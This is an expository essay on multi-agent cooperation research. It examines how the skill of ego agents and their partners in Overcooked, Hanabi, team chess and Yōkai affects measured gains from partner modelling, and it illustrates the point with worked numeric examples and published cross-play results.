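# How skilled should the agents be in studies of cooperation?

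## The choice between optimal and merely competent partners

Studies of cooperation pair an artificial agent with a partner, either another program or a person, and measure how well the two do together. Researchers must decide whether the partner should perform the task almost perfectly or only competently, and the same for the agent being tested.

*Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) uses the example of cooks who share a kitchen and may not speak to explain how guessing what a partner will do might help. Each order of soup needs someone to fetch the vegetables, someone to chop and cook them, and someone to serve. Bob stands nearest the vegetables, so the others can infer that he should fetch them. When he starts walking that way, they take it as confirmation and turn to something else. To test whether such guessing helps, a researcher can build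 two versions of a cook that differ only in whether they infer what their partner is about to do, and compare how many soups are made with each.

The number of soups served may depend on how skilled the cooks are. Suppose there is exactly one best way to run this kitchen and both cooks follow it. Each then does what the other's plan requires, so the cook that guesses learns nothing new and the two versions serve the same number of soups. If the partner instead chops fast but serves slowly, or reaches for a plate when the pot still needs an onion, a cook that notices can rearrange the work, while one that does not will stand waiting at the pot. A researcher who tested only the perfect partner would report that guessing is useless, even though she had no evidence about other partners.

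### Terms

The kitchen is a **common-payoff task**, meaning that all agents receive the same score, so no one gains by harming another. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why skill matters more here than in a contest. In the competitive game, the program plans for the human's best play, which would leave it with 3 points, but the human blunders and the program gets 7. In the common-payoff game, its plan assumes the human will take the best branch, worth 8 points to both, but the human takes another and both get 1. In a common-payoff task, a partner's mistake lowers everyone's score, and the loss is greatest when the other agent's plan assumed perfect play.

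A **policy** is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation, such as "if the pot holds fewer than three onions, fetch one". The **ego agent** is the agent under test, and the **partner** is whoever shares the kitchen with it. J(π, π′) is the average score when the ego agent follows π and the partner follows π′. The **best response** to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses J*(π′) for that score, which is the maximum of J(π, π′) over all π. If the partner only chops, the best response is to do everything else, but the pair may still produce few soups. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent directly with the simulated human it would later meet, as a "gold standard". Even that pair scored lower than agents trained and paired with copies of themselves, because the simulated human's limits held the score down.

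**Partner modelling** means estimating a partner's goals, beliefs, habits or ability and using that estimate. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or current plan. **Theory of mind**, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others, usually means an explicit model of this kind.

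A **near-optimal agent** scores close to the best possible on the task, usually when its partner is a copy of itself. A **competent agent** reliably makes progress but falls clearly short of the best. Both descriptions involve a partner. Lim and colleagues call the planner in their kitchen optimal because it takes the shortest path to its chosen job and prefers jobs with a high reward after subtracting the walk. But a plan that is excellent for a cook working alone can be mediocre for a pair. The basic version of the planner ignores what the other cook intends, so two of them can set off for the same job when one would do.

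The remaining terms concern how familiar the two agents are with each other. **Self-play** means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. **Cross-play** means testing an agent with partners that trained separately. **Zero-shot coordination** is cooperation with a partner the agent has never practised with. In **ad hoc teamwork**, the agent joins teammates it did not train with and adapts to them during the task, as a new cook might after discovering that a colleague is slow with plates.

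Papers define ad hoc play differently. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses the term when an agent's unfamiliar partner was trained by a different learning algorithm, and uses "zero-shot coordination" when the partner was trained by the same algorithm from a different random start. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposes letting an ad hoc agent watch ten games among its future teammates before it joins them. Two studies of ad hoc play may therefore differ considerably in how much an agent can learn about its partners beforehand.

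### Skill, intention and convention

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) separates a partner's capabilities, what it is able to do, from its goals and preferences, what it wants to do. In the paper's example, a household robot notices that the person it works with never carries the bulky objects. The person may prefer to leave them or may be unable to lift them. The robot should divide the work differently in the two cases, though the behaviour it has seen so far is the same.

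*Skill* is how well the partner executes what it sets out to do. Tisnikar and colleagues represent it as a list of capabilities that the partner either has or lacks, and an action that requires a missing capability has no effect. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) use speed instead in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Their partners must wait a set number of time steps between actions, with one waiting time for preparing ingredients and another for serving soup, so a partner can be quick at one job and slow at the other. The ego agent needs to know which job the partner is good at, and a single overall skill score would hide this.

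A partner's *intention* is the subtask he is currently pursuing. In Lim and colleagues' study, the cook with a theory of mind infers it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. For each possible subtask, the program calculates how likely a cook pursuing it would be to take the step just observed, and shifts its belief towards the subtasks that make the step likely. If the partner seems to be pursuing the subtask that the ego agent had chosen, and is closer to it, the ego agent gives it up. The inference depends on the partner's skill, because a capable cook walks more or less directly to where he is going, while an erratic cook's steps reveal much less about his aims. A more skilled partner may therefore be easier to read, even where reading him brings less benefit.

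A partner's *convention* is the one it follows among several equally good ways to coordinate. Jha and colleagues built a small game to isolate it. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score only when they stand on different green squares, which are equally far away. "Red goes up, blue goes down" works perfectly, and so does the reverse, but a red player from a team that uses one rule and a blue player from a team that uses the other will head for the same square. Walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a kitchen counter is also a convention. Two cooks who choose different directions don't lack skill, and both may intend to deliver the same soup.

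A poor score with a stranger can come from any of these sources. If partners in a study differ in both skill and convention, researchers cannot tell from the score alone which difference the ego agent failed to handle.

A study can vary the skill of the ego agent or of its partner while holding the other fixed. Carroll and colleagues varied the ego agent, pairing several kinds of agent with one simulated human in each kitchen. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied the partner, whose waiting time ranged from one step to nine during training while the ego agent's stayed at two. They chose two because a faster ego agent could dominate the work and a slower one would hold up learning. The two designs address different questions, since weakening the partner changes what there is to discover about it, while weakening the ego agent changes what it can do with that discovery.

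### The testbeds

Most of the relevant experiments use one of a few games. *Overcooked* is a 2016 commercial video game about hurried cooks, and Carroll and colleagues wrote a simplified version for research. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns all players 20 points. The research version has five standard kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to different jobs. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Coordination Ring, they must agree on how to move around a loop, and in Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports cross-play scores for all five. Scores from different versions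 of the game are not comparable. Lim and colleagues, for example, built their own kitchens, added chopping and awarded up to 150 points a dish.

*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The group builds five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, so a perfect score is 25. It starts with eight hint tokens, and a player spends one to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one number. Literal hints cannot cover all the cards that the group needs to play, so good players also consider why a hint was given. A player told about a red card, for example, may infer that it can be played now. Hanabi therefore mainly tests reasoning about beliefs and conventions for what a hint means. Bard and colleagues set two challenges in the game, scoring highly in self-play and playing well with unknown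 teammates, and they remark that people in groups of mixed skill routinely manage the second.

In *team chess*, two agents of very different strength play on the same side. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) uses two formats. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak player makes it, and the two may not consult. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player picks the move. The weak player is usually Maia, a program that imitates human players of a chosen level, here roughly the 20th percentile on a popular chess website. The strong player is usually Leela, an open-source program of superhuman strength. Teammates share a result but play against another team, so team chess is a common-payoff task only within each side. An agent can gain by exploiting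 weak opponents as well as by helping a weak partner.

### The two positions

The main argument for near-optimal agents concerns measurement. A perfect score means the same thing in every laboratory, and researchers who use the best available partner don't have to justify a particular set of flaws. Using merely competent partners always requires choosing how they fall short. Carroll and colleagues trained five candidate simulated humans of each kind for every kitchen, then picked by hand so that the one used for testing would score slightly better than the one used for training. They also added a rule that made a stuck cook move at random. These decisions are sensible, but another group could have made different ones. Weak partners also raise the suspicion that modelling only compensates for defects that better training would remove.

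The preference for optimal partners also has a history in competitive games. According to Albrecht and Stone, the dominant approach in chess was to plan against an opponent assumed to make no mistakes. Bard and colleagues explain that this makes sense when two players have strictly opposed interests, because any equilibrium policy (one that neither player can improve on alone) guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, because the worth of a policy depends on the teammates' policies. Optimal partners are also often unavailable. Carroll and colleagues could run their near-optimal planner on only two of the five kitchens. Bard and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best play in a generalised Hanabi is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, even for a player who can see every card. In practice, the "optimal" partner tends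 to be the strongest agent that somebody has managed to train, which is a much less repeatable standard than a true optimum.

Those who favour competent agents argue from the partners an agent will meet in practice. Hamade and colleagues point out that powerful programs often work with people or much weaker programs, and they found that a standard near-optimal chess engine is an inadequate partner in such pairings. Tisnikar and colleagues likewise expect human collaborators to act suboptimally on tasks that allow several strategies. Testing an ego agent only with optimal partners therefore reveals little about how well it will work in ordinary use.

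Competent partners also leave room for modelling to help, but a researcher can overstate that benefit by choosing partners whose faults happen to suit the model being tested. A strong ego agent may earn its points by working around a weak partner, so a high score does not prove cooperation. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) reports that leading agents in Overcooked often showed little interdependence with their human teammates, and that reward did not necessarily track how well the team worked together.

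None of the studies discussed here states outright that near-optimal policies hide the benefit of modelling; that worry is inferred from several lines of work. Mon-Williams and colleagues come closest. They call it critical to their test that the ego agent's best policy should depend on its partner's hidden traits, since only then does knowing those traits raise the score. Even with varied partners in their kitchens, the ego agent's memory held much less information about the partner's speeds when it could not direct which job the partner did. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma*, report a suggestive result from a simulated population. Strategies with theory of mind came to prevail provided that the agents were boundedly rational (limited in how well they reason) and uncertain about higher gains later on. But players'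 interests can conflict in their game, so the result supports the worry about common-payoff tasks only by analogy.

These findings support the worry only if near-optimal partners are all alike, so that an agent that has met one has nothing to learn about the next. That is true in a kitchen with a single best plan, but not in Hanabi. Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi agents that averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, yet some of them scored almost nothing with one another.

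## When knowing the partner changes the score

An ego agent gains from knowing its partner only if the knowledge changes what it does. Researchers can therefore calculate, before building a partner model, the most it could add to the score, provided they know which partners the agent will meet and how well each policy would do with each partner.

### A formula for the gain

Let t stand for a type of partner, such as "quick at chopping, slow at serving", and suppose that each type makes up a known share of the population. As before, J is the pair's average score, now written J(π, t). The **value of partner modelling** is

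V = E[ max J(π, t) ] − max E[ J(π, t) ]

where E averages over the partner types and max picks the best policy π. In the first term, the ego agent learns the partner's type before it starts, at no cost, and plays the best response to it. In the second, it has to choose one policy and use it with everybody. Decision theorists call a difference of this kind the expected value of perfect information, and treat it as the most that anyone should pay for a forecast. It is never negative, because an agent that knows the type can always ignore it.

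V also appears in research on ad hoc teamwork under another name. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines a policy's regret with a given set of teammates as the best score achievable with them minus the policy's score. Bayesian regret is the paper's term for the average of this regret over the population. V is therefore the smallest Bayesian regret any single fixed policy can have.

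However, V depends on what counts as a fixed policy. Villin and colleagues let a policy depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Under that definition, "delegate once, and stop if it goes badly" is a single policy even though it adapts to the partner, so the second term of the formula would include much of the benefit of modelling. For V to measure modelling, a fixed policy may respond to the state of the task, such as an empty pot, but not to evidence about the partner. The two sometimes overlap, since a pot that has stood empty for fifty steps is itself evidence of a slow partner. One workable way to separate them is to require that a fixed policy have no memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues included a memoryless network among their comparison agents, and such an agent can react to an empty pot but cannot tell how long it has been empty.

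### Which partners make modelling worthwhile

An invented example shows how much depends on the population. The ego agent can delegate a job to its partner, who succeeds with probability s. Success earns 10 points and failure earns nothing, so delegating earns an average of 10s points. The ego agent can instead do a smaller job alone, which always earns 6 points, so delegating is better only when s is above 0.6.

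| Partners' success rates (equal shares) | Always delegate | Always work alone | Choose knowing s | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

With partners at 0.9 and 1.0, the ego agent should always delegate, so it gains nothing from knowing which one it has met. Replacing them with partners at 0 and 0.1 leaves the gain at zero, because the ego agent should then always work alone. For this knowledge to raise the score, the partners' skills must fall on both sides of the point where the best response changes, as they do at 0.2 and 1.0.

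In the six-level population, the best fixed policy is to work alone. Compared with the best choice for each partner, it loses nothing with the four partners at or below 0.6, 2 points with the partner at 0.8, and 4 points with the partner at 1.0. Knowing each partner's skill therefore adds an average of 1 point per partner. The gain comes only from partners for whom the fixed policy is wrong, so it shrinks if they are rare or if the mistake loses few points. With two partners on either side of the threshold, at 0.5 and 0.7, knowing which is which adds an average of only half a point. If nine partners in ten are at 1.0 and the tenth is at 0.2, it adds 0.4.

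The largest gain from modelling partners in this task is 2.4 points, which occurs when 60% of partners always succeed and 40% always fail. A researcher could therefore report any gain between 0 and 2.4 points by changing only the mix of partners. Villin and colleagues raise a related concern that the usual practice of drawing training partners in equal shares optimises an agent only for that mix. A reported benefit of modelling likewise means little unless the mix of partners is also reported.

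Partners in a study therefore need to differ in the best response to them, not only in how they behave. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, group partners in this way. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is a *minimum* coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without one. In the delegation task, the minimum coverage set has two members, "delegate" and "work alone", however many levels of skill the partners have. Partners with skill levels of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 behave differently but have the same best response, so adding more of them enlarges a study without giving the ego agent anything new to adapt to.

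A partner can also be so bad that nothing the ego agent does affects the score, such as a cook who blocks the only serving hatch for the whole game. Villin and colleagues point out that every policy has zero regret in such a case, since all policies score the same. They exclude these cases by assuming that, whoever the teammates are, at least two policies score differently. A study of modelling needs a stronger condition. Working alone earns far more than delegating with the partners at 0 and 0.1, so they satisfy the assumption, but modelling them is still worthless.

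### When the ego agent can manage alone

Now suppose the ego agent is skilled enough to earn 10 alone instead of 6. Delegating never earns more than 10, so working alone is a best response to every partner. The gain from modelling is therefore zero for every population of partners, including those with partners on both sides of the old threshold. A near-optimal ego agent can thus hide the benefit of modelling, just as near-optimal partners can.

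The gain from knowing the partner rises and then falls as the ego agent earns more alone. With the six-level population, an ego agent that earns nothing alone should always delegate, so it gains nothing from knowing more about its partner. The gain is about 0.7 if it earns 3 alone, 1.5 at 5, 1 at 6, and about 0.3 at 8. The gain is largest when relying on the partner and acting alone are close to equally good choices.

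That result assumes that the ego agent's skill raises only what it can earn alone. If skill doubled both payoffs, to 20s for delegating and 12 for working alone, the gain would double too. In a kitchen like Forced Coordination, even a perfect ego agent has no way to score alone. Whether a very skilled ego agent hides the benefit therefore depends on the task, and a researcher can check this by measuring how much the agent earns with a partner who does nothing.

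### What a real agent can collect

V is an upper limit because it assumes that the ego agent knows the partner's type from the start, whereas a real agent must spend part of the game finding out. In the earlier example with partners at 0.2 and 1.0, a sensible ego agent that plays several rounds with the same partner delegates until the first failure and then works alone, since the better partner never fails. Over ten rounds it averages 7.75 points a round, which is 1.75 more than the best fixed policy and 0.25 less than an agent that knew the type in advance. Over two rounds it averages 6.8. In a game of one round it gains nothing, because the evidence arrives after the only decision. Short games can therefore make modelling the partner look useless even when the partners are well chosen.

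A real agent may also judge wrongly. In the population where nine partners in ten are perfect and the tenth is at 0.2, always delegating earns 9.2. An agent that judges each partner and acts on that judgment will occasionally avoid a bad delegation, but it will also sometimes refuse to delegate to a perfect partner. If it is equally accurate about both kinds, it must be right nine times in ten just to match one that always delegates. An agent that weighed its evidence against the known share of each kind would avoid this loss, because it would keep delegating until it had strong evidence against a partner.

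*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) shows how much a wrong model of another agent can hurt a planner, although its setting is a contest. The agents command armies on a map, and each planning program was given a model of its opponent that included the odds at which the opponent would attack. One program plans by randomly altering a sequence of moves and keeping the improvements. When its model assumed the opponent would wait for odds of 10 to 1, it did better than the version without a model only against opponents whose real threshold was 9 or 10. In a tournament, the version without a model won 57% of its games, while versions with one of five fixed models won between 51% and 54%. A second planner, which searches a tree of possible moves, was much less affected by bad models. Goodman and Lucas suspected that the first planner suffered because it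 looked further ahead, but bad models still hurt its results sharply when they cut its plans to a single move. The figures don't carry over to a shared kitchen, because these agents were opponents rather than teammates, but they do show that an experiment which finds no benefit from a model may have tested a poor model, or a planner that uses models badly.

### Reading an erratic partner

In the delegation example, skill is a success rate. Researchers often use the **softmax** rule to describe how a partner chooses among several actions. Under this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × the action's value). At β = 0 the partner chooses at random, and as β grows, the partner picks the best action more reliably. If one action is worth one unit more than another, the partner favours it by odds of e^β to 1.

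The same β can describe different levels of skill, depending on the units of value. Lim and colleagues set β at 0.5 for the choice of the next subtask in their kitchen. They gave chopping an internal reward of 20 and picking up an ingredient a reward of 10, less one point for every step of walking. If both jobs are possible and equally far away, their cook prefers chopping by odds of about 148 to 1. If two jobs carry the same reward and one is a single step closer, it prefers the closer one by only 1.6 to 1. Some papers, such as *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), divide the value by β instead of multiplying by it, so a higher β means the person acts more randomly.

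Noise of this kind makes a partner's goal harder to infer. In another invented example, the partner has one of two goals, equally likely beforehand, and favours steps towards its own goal by odds of e^β to 1. By Bayes' rule, each step towards a goal multiplies the odds on that goal by e^β. At β = 3, the ego agent is 95% confident after one step. At β = 0.5, it is only 62% confident after one step and 92% confident after five steps towards the same goal.

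At β = 0.5, however, the partner rarely takes five steps in the same direction. It takes the correct step only 62% of the time, so it takes five correct steps in a row about one time in eleven. More often its steps partly cancel out, and after any five steps the goal that looks more likely is the true one about 72% of the time. To reach 95% confidence, the ego agent needs to see six more steps in one direction than in the other. That takes 22 steps on average, and in a short game the soup may be finished by then.

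These figures assume that the ego agent knows β. If it mistakes an erratic partner for a careful one, it will be 95% sure after a single step when the evidence supports only 62%. In the extreme case, it assumes that the partner never errs. Albrecht and Stone note that assuming deterministic choices makes models easier to learn and plans easier to compute, but doesn't allow for the mistakes that people often make. Under that assumption, one stray step would permanently rule out a goal. Lim and colleagues prevented this by adding one imaginary observation of every possible action to their counts, so that no step was impossible under any goal.

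### Why the benefit may peak at middling skill

If weaker partners leave more to gain but are harder to read, an agent may benefit most from knowing its partner when that partner is moderately skilled. Milli and colleagues proved results that support both halves of this argument. In their model, a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. She gives an order in each round, and the robot either obeys or acts on its own estimate of what she wants. If she is perfectly rational, the robot can do no better than obey, so working out her preferences adds nothing. The less optimal her orders, the more the robot eventually gains from inferring what she wants. But worse orders are also noisier evidence of her preferences, and in their simulations the robot took longer to reach the higher gain.

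A simplified, invented version of their set-up shows the peak. One of two buttons is correct throughout the game, and only the person knows which. In each round she names a button, and the odds that she names the correct one are e^β to 1. An obedient robot presses the button she has just named, while a modelling robot presses the one she has named most often so far. After five rounds, the two robots compare as follows.

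| β | Obedient robot correct | Modelling robot correct | Gain after five orders | Gain if the robot knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 72% | 10 points | 38 points |
| 1.2 | 77% | 92% | 15 points | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 99% | 11 points | 12 points |
| 3 | 95% | nearly 100% | 5 points | 5 points |

The last column falls steadily as the person becomes more reliable, because she makes fewer errors for the robot to correct. The gain after five orders peaks near β = 1.2. With a less reliable person, five orders are too few for the robot to find the answer, and with a more reliable one, obedience already does nearly as well. With more orders, the peak would move towards less reliable people, since the robot would have time to average out their mistakes. The level of skill at which modelling is most useful therefore depends on the number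 of orders, even in this small game.

The argument depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real study. It assumes that there is little to learn about a highly skilled partner, which is false when near-optimal partners follow different conventions. It also assumes that the robot can do the whole job once it knows what to do. In a kitchen, the result depends partly on the partner's own work, and a weak partner still chops slowly when the robot has correctly inferred his intention.

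The partner's goal must also stay the same while the evidence accumulates. If a cook starts a new job every few steps, 22 steps of watching will mix evidence about several goals. Albrecht and Stone write that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the difficulty of tracking such changes.

Most important, the rule that weaker partners are harder to read applies to partners who err at random. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that, in all three of its environments, some kinds and amounts of irrationality let a robot infer a person's goals better than perfectly rational behaviour did, provided that the robot had the correct model of the irrationality. In one of its examples, a person who plans far ahead may take the same route whatever she wants, while a short-sighted person heads for whatever attracts her nearby, which reveals her preferences. A cook with a consistent bad habit may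 likewise be easier to read than a perfect one. Researchers who create weaker partners by adding random actions to a good policy therefore make the rule true by construction.

### No benefit, or no room to show it

If a study finds equal scores with and without modelling, V may be zero, or there may be a **ceiling effect**, in which the scores hide differences between agents because all of them are near the maximum. The ego agent that earns 10 alone gets no benefit from modelling, since knowing its partner could not improve its result on any measure of points earned. In a ceiling effect, modelling does improve the result, but the score is already too close to its maximum to show the improvement.

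The delegation task can produce a ceiling too. In the earlier example, an ego agent earns 6 points a round alone and meets partners at 0.2 and 1.0 for ten rounds. The agent that delegates until the first failure earns 77.5 points on average, against 60 for the one that always works alone. If the researchers award full marks for 50 points and ignore anything above that, both agents get full marks in every game, because working alone always earns 60 and delegating until the first failure earns at least 54. The scores then don't show the average advantage of 17.5 points.

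High scores do not reliably distinguish the two. The population at 0 and 0.1 averages 6 points where a good partner would have allowed 10, yet modelling adds nothing. A pair of Hanabi players who average 24.5 out of 25 leave at most half a point for modelling to add. Even if modelling does add that half point, a study with few games could easily fail to distinguish it from the luck of the cards.

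A better check is to estimate V directly, by training a separate agent for each partner and comparing those agents' average score with that of the best single fixed policy. Villin and colleagues estimated best responses this way for a cooking game, with ten million steps of training for each combination of teammates. If agents trained for their partners do no better on an uncapped score, the population probably offers nothing to adapt to, although undertrained agents would make a real gain look smaller. If they do better on the uncapped score but not on the reported one, the problem is the scoring, and researchers can remove the cap or count the time each pair takes to finish. Neither remedy would help with the ego agent that earns 10 alone, since it earns those points with any partner.

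## Why highly skilled partners can still be hard to coordinate with

Suppose an ego agent meets two partners equally often in a narrow corridor. Both are perfect at the task, but one always goes left and the other always goes right. The pair earns 10 points if the ego agent makes the matching choice and nothing otherwise. Any fixed policy averages 5 points, while an agent that knows which partner it has met earns 10. The value of partner modelling is therefore 5 points, even though the partners are equally skilled. In the delegation task, where partners differed only in skill, this value could not exceed 2.4 for any population.

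This is the strongest case for testing with optimal partners. Researchers can test whether modelling helps without making anyone worse at the task, and weaker partners may even reduce the benefit. If each partner takes its usual side only 80% of the time, an informed agent earns 8 points and the best fixed policy still earns 5, so the gain from modelling falls from 5 to 3. A perfect partner is also easy to predict. Over ten rounds with the same partner, an agent that guesses in the first round and then copies the side its partner took averages 9.5 points a round.

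The case depends on the partners following different conventions. If nine in ten go left, knowing which way a partner goes adds only 1 point, and if all of them go left, it adds nothing. Near-optimal play therefore makes it hard to see the benefit of modelling partners only when the best response is much the same for all optimal partners.

Knowing the partner also helps less when a safe action is available. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with three actions. Two players earn 2 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The third action guarantees 1 point whatever the other player does. If half of the partners choose the first action and half choose the second, an agent that knows its partner's choice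 earns 2 points. An agent that doesn't know does best by taking the safe action for 1 point, so knowing the partner adds 1. Without the safe action, the uninformed agent would average 0, and knowing the partner would add 2.

### Ten levers

Conventions usually arise by accident during training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

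An agent trained in self-play controls both players, so it learns to pull one of the nine better levers and earns 1 point every time. The nine are interchangeable, and chance events in training determine which one it learns. Two agents from separate training runs will pull the same lever about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times, and the self-play agents earned the full point when paired with themselves but failed when paired with one another.

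Other-Play, the paper's training method, uses the game's symmetries to avoid this. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but the 0.9 lever cannot be swapped with any of them. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself relabelled by a random symmetry φ, so it learns the policy π with the highest average J(π, φ(π)). The copy matches the agent's choice of a 1-point lever only one time in nine, but always matches its choice of the 0.9 lever. The agent therefore settles on the 0.9 lever, the one lever that self-play would never choose, and earns 0.9 with any other agent trained in the same way.

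Modelling the partner helps much more with self-play agents than with Other-Play agents. If self-play agents are spread evenly over the nine levers, an agent that knows which lever its partner will pull earns 1 point, 0.89 more than the best fixed policy, which earns 0.11. Modelling adds nothing with Other-Play agents, because they all pull the same lever. Yet the self-play agents are slightly better by self-play score, the usual measure of skill.

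However, Other-Play does not teach an agent to adapt. If an Other-Play agent meets a self-play agent, it pulls the 0.9 lever, its partner pulls another, and both get nothing. Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that the partner has also been prepared to play with strangers. Under that assumption, they prove that no other training rule would serve a pair of designers better if the levers have no labels the designers could agree on.

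### Hanabi's changing results

In Hanabi, swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used colour swaps as their symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the network and the seed (the number that sets the random events in a training run), and paired every agent with every other. Forkel and colleagues later varied only the seed. The table gives average two-player scores out of 25.

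| Year | Training method | With itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| 2020 | Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| 2020 | Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| 2020 | Prediction and Other-Play together | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| 2025 | Self-play with a small bonus for randomness | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2025 | Self-play with a larger bonus for randomness | 24.48 | 24.45 |

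Every method in the table produced agents that played very well with copies of themselves, but their scores with unfamiliar partners ranged from 2.52 to 24.45. The 2020 self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another read the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

Forkel and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem without telling the agents about any symmetries. They used a standard training algorithm that gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, and raised the weight on that bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. They also proved, for an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. An arbitrary code is worth learning only if the partner follows it reliably, and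 a partner who keeps acting partly at random does not.

The last two rows of the table show why "we used near-optimal partners" is an incomplete description of a study. The two groups of agents differ by 0.03 points in self-play. If the partners come from the group trained with the larger bonus, a fixed policy already averages about 24.45, so modelling can add little more than half a point. If they come from the other group, an agent that knew its partner's code could score about 24.5, while an agent with a code of its own averages 15.45. A well-chosen fixed policy might close some of that nine-point gap, but modelling could still add a lot. The gap is even larger with four players, where agents trained with the small bonus average 24.59 with themselves and 0.31 with one another.

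### A harder game

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, conclude that Hanabi has become less useful for comparing new methods because agents trained from different random seeds can now play it together almost perfectly. They propose Yōkai instead, a cooperative card game in which players gather face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and reveals or places a hint. Hints may show several colours and need not be true. A player can also end the game early, which earns far more points if the cards are grouped but forfeits the win if they are not. To end it safely, she has to use her partner's moves to make inferences about cards she has never seen.

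In the simplest version of Yōkai, with two players and nine cards, the best methods averaged 7.5 points with their own training partners. Other-Play scored best with partners from other seeds, but its agents averaged only 4.8 with them, compared with 6.6 with their own. The method that had almost closed this gap in Hanabi fell from 7.5 with its own partners to 4.1 with others. When its agents ended a game early, they won 99% of the time with their own partners and 69% of the time with others. Forkel and colleagues had also tried Yōkai, and found that the gap closed only when the bonus for randomness was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

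Many of the incompatible conventions seem to concern where on the board to gather the cards. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave Other-Play only the colour symmetries, its agents scored 7.6 with copies of themselves and 2.1 with one another. When they gave it only rotations of the board, the scores were 6.4 and 4.8. Using Other-Play therefore requires knowing which symmetries matter, which is harder to work out in Yōkai than in Hanabi.

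Yōkai brings back the situation in the corridor, where capable partners call for different responses. Other-Play and the bonus for randomness both try to remove these differences in training rather than adapt to them during play. The remaining gap therefore shows room for partner modelling, but not that a partner model could close it. It is unclear how close to optimal these agents are. The theoretical maximum is 20, but reaching it would require ending the game before looking at any cards. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report, only as a rough illustration, that five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7. These people had to remember the cards they had seen, whereas the agents received reminders.

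### Partners outside the training method

Near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi shows that highly skilled agents can be compatible. It provides much less evidence about weaker partners, because both players in those tests were strong and had learned by the same method.

A change in the partner's conventions alone can lower scores. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built simulated human partners for Hanabi from more than 100,000 two-player games on a website whose players share a set of conventions. They trained programs to imitate the players, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. These partners averaged 22.76 with each other. An Other-Play agent averaged 13.91 with them, and an ordinary self-play agent averaged 10.16. The best agent trained without human games scored 21.04 with them. It used Off-Belief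 Learning, in which an agent interprets past moves as if a simpler, earlier policy had made them.

These partners are good players, so most of the loss probably comes from unfamiliar conventions rather than weak play. An agent trained using a model that imitates the full set of human games scored 22.59 with them, 1.55 more than the Off-Belief agent. That difference is a rough estimate of the value of knowing how this community plays, but it doesn't include the value of telling its members apart.

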